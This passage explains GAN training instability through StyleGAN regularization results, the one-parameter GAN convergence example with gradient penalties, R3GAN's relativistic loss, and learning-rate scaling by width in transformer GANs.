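Path length fell by about a fifth on faces and a third on cars, as intended. FID barely changed on faces but rose by 21 percent on cars, and recall fell. Karras and colleagues see a trade-off between smoothness and FID when the training images vary more than aligned faces do. FID measures shape poorly, so some of the cars may have improved in ways it doesn't capture, but the drop in recall suggests a real loss of variety.

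They kept the regularizer partly because it made training more consistent, though they give no figures for this. The StyleGAN without it wasn't collapsing, so the experiment is better evidence about image quality than about the causes of collapse.

### A GAN with one parameter in each network

Mathematicians have also studied instability by asking whether training would converge even in the simplest case. In *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?*, Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin (2018) constructed a GAN in which every real data point is the number 0. The generator always outputs a number $\theta$, and the discriminator gives any number $x$ the score $\psi x$, where a higher score means "generated". Training should end with both parameters at 0.

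With the simplest loss, $\psi\theta$, the generator lowers the score of its output and the discriminator raises it. At a learning rate $h$, one step is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - h\,\psi \qquad \psi \leftarrow \psi + h\,\theta$$

The $R_1$ penalty becomes $\frac{\gamma}{2}\psi^2$ in this example, which changes the discriminator's step to $\psi + h(\theta - \gamma\psi)$. Starting from $\theta = 1$ and $\psi = 0$, with $h = 0.5$ and $\gamma = 1$, the parameters develop as follows:

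| Step | $\theta$ | $\psi$ | $\theta$ with penalty | $\psi$ with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 1.38 | 0.38 | 0.75 |
| 4 | −0.44 | 1.50 | 0.00 | 0.56 |
| 5 | −1.19 | 1.28 | −0.28 | 0.28 |
| 6 | −1.83 | 0.69 | −0.42 | 0.00 |

Without the penalty, the generator is nearly correct at step 3, but the discriminator's slope is then close to its steepest and pushes the generator past the target. The slope later reverses and pushes the generator back, and each swing is wider than the last. With the penalty, the slope flattens as the generator approaches 0, and the swings shrink.

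Mescheder and colleagues proved that the outward spiral occurs for every learning rate when both networks update at once, and that this also holds for the original GAN loss. If the networks take turns and the learning rates are small, the parameters circle the solution without approaching it. The example also violates an assumption in Heusel and colleagues' convergence proof, and their method of giving each network its own learning rate did not make it converge.

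Real images resemble the example because they occupy only a thin surface in the space of all possible pixel values. Even when the generator reproduces them perfectly, the unpenalized loss does not make the discriminator flat in directions that lead off the surface, and any remaining slope can push the generator away again. For full-size GANs, Mescheder and colleagues proved that $R_1$ makes training converge if it starts close enough to the solution, the learning rates are small enough and some further conditions hold. The same is true of $R_2$, which applies the penalty at generated images.

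This gives a reason for penalizing the discriminator's gradient, but it doesn't fully explain BigGAN's behavior. The theorem covers any positive penalty strength, but BigGAN needed a strength above 0.5. BigGAN may have been far from the solution, where the theorem doesn't apply. The toy model also predicts oscillation around good images rather than a sudden collapse.

### R3GAN and the gradient at generated images

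Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025), in *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!*, extended the theory to a different loss and then tested whether the guarantee was enough in practice. Their model, R3GAN, builds on Jolicoeur-Martineau (2018), in *The relativistic discriminator*, which trains the discriminator to judge whether a real image is more realistic than a randomly chosen generated one. The version in R3GAN compares the images in pairs:

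$$\mathbb{E}_{z,\,x}\left[f\big(D(G(z)) - D(x)\big)\right]$$

where $f(t) = -\log(1 + e^{-t})$. As in the toy example, the generator lowers this quantity and the discriminator raises it. Huang and colleagues proved that training with this loss alone does not always converge, and that adding either $R_1$ or $R_2$ gives the same kind of local guarantee as for the original loss.

They then trained small networks on images with 1,000 equally common combinations of digits:

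| Loss | With $R_1$ only | With $R_1$ and $R_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Original GAN loss | Diverged | 693 combinations |
| Relativistic loss | Diverged | 1,000 combinations |

Adding the second penalty made training stable, and the relativistic loss then prevented mode dropping. With $R_1$ alone, training diverged early under both losses, even though both have the theoretical guarantee. For the relativistic loss, no penalty strength from 0.1 to 100 helped. The guarantee is only local, so it evidently helps little when training starts far from the solution.

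In the failed runs, the discriminator's gradient at generated images exploded. Huang and colleagues explain that a powerful discriminator can satisfy $R_1$ by being flat around the real images it has memorized while remaining very steep around generated ones. Steepness is most harmful there because the generator learns only from the gradient at generated images.

This is the best explanation of a breakdown so far, because it identifies a gradient that reaches the generator directly, and limiting that gradient prevented the failure. However, the evidence comes from small networks that diverged early in training, and the gradient exploded as training failed, so it's unclear whether it gives advance warning. BigGAN's generator weights, by contrast, grew long before the collapse, but controlling them did not prevent it. Adding a weak $R_2$ penalty to BigGAN would test whether the explanation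 holds there too. If it does, training should remain stable with a smaller loss of quality than $R_1$ alone caused.

Stable training alone improved the images only slightly. The new loss lowered the FID of a stripped-down StyleGAN2 from 12.46 to 11.65 on 256×256 face images, and changes to the architecture then lowered it to 7.05. Huang and colleagues tested ImageNet only at sizes up to 64×64 and left larger sizes to later work.

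### Learning rate and width in transformer GANs

Hyun and colleagues trained GAT, the transformer GAN with idle early blocks, on ImageNet at 256 by 256 pixels, using the R3GAN loss with an approximate form of both penalties. Training still diverged when they enlarged the networks without changing the learning rate. They attribute the divergence to the width of the layers (the number of channels).

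Suppose a channel adds up 384 inputs of typical size 1, and one update moves every weight by 0.0004 in the direction that raises the sum. The sum then rises by about 0.15. With 768 inputs, the same update raises it by about 0.31, so a network twice as wide changes its output twice as fast. To keep the speed constant, they reduce the learning rate $\eta$ in proportion to the width $C$:

$$\eta_{\text{model}} = \eta_{\text{base}} \cdot \frac{C_{\text{base}}}{C_{\text{model}}}$$

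They tested the rule by swapping the learning rates of two models. The scores are FIDs computed on 5,000 images:

| Width | Learning rate 0.0004 | Learning rate 0.0002 |
|---|---|---|
| 384 | 22.08 (rule) | 26.41 |
| 768 | 56.72 (diverged) | 15.61 (rule) |

The wider model clearly diverges at the higher rate. But the test involves only one doubling, and any rule that lowers the rate enough for wider models would pass it. The test also widened both networks at once, so it doesn't show which one caused the divergence.

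In their 2026 work on CAT, which aligns the generator's intermediate images, the same researchers report that they could enlarge the generator without lowering its learning rate. They kept the discriminator's width at 768 and the learning rate at 0.0002 throughout. The largest model, whose generator has 960 million parameters, improved steadily for 150,000 steps.

The two results conflict less than they seem to. CAT's small and medium generators are both 768 channels wide and differ only in depth, so GAT's rule would also give them a learning rate of 0.0002. Only the largest generator, at 1,280 channels, breaks the rule. It trained at 0.0002 instead of 0.00012, or about 1.7 times the prescribed rate, which is less than the factor of two that made GAT diverge. CAT also uses stronger gradient penalties than GAT did for most of its training, which may let it tolerate a higher learning rate.

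The limit may instead depend mainly on the discriminator. CAT's discriminator never became wider, and its learning rate always matched the rule. BigGAN doesn't clearly show which network matters more, because raising either one's learning rate late in training caused collapse. Repeating Hyun and colleagues' swap experiment with one network at a time could settle this, first giving the 768-channel generator the higher rate while the discriminator keeps the lower one, and then the reverse.
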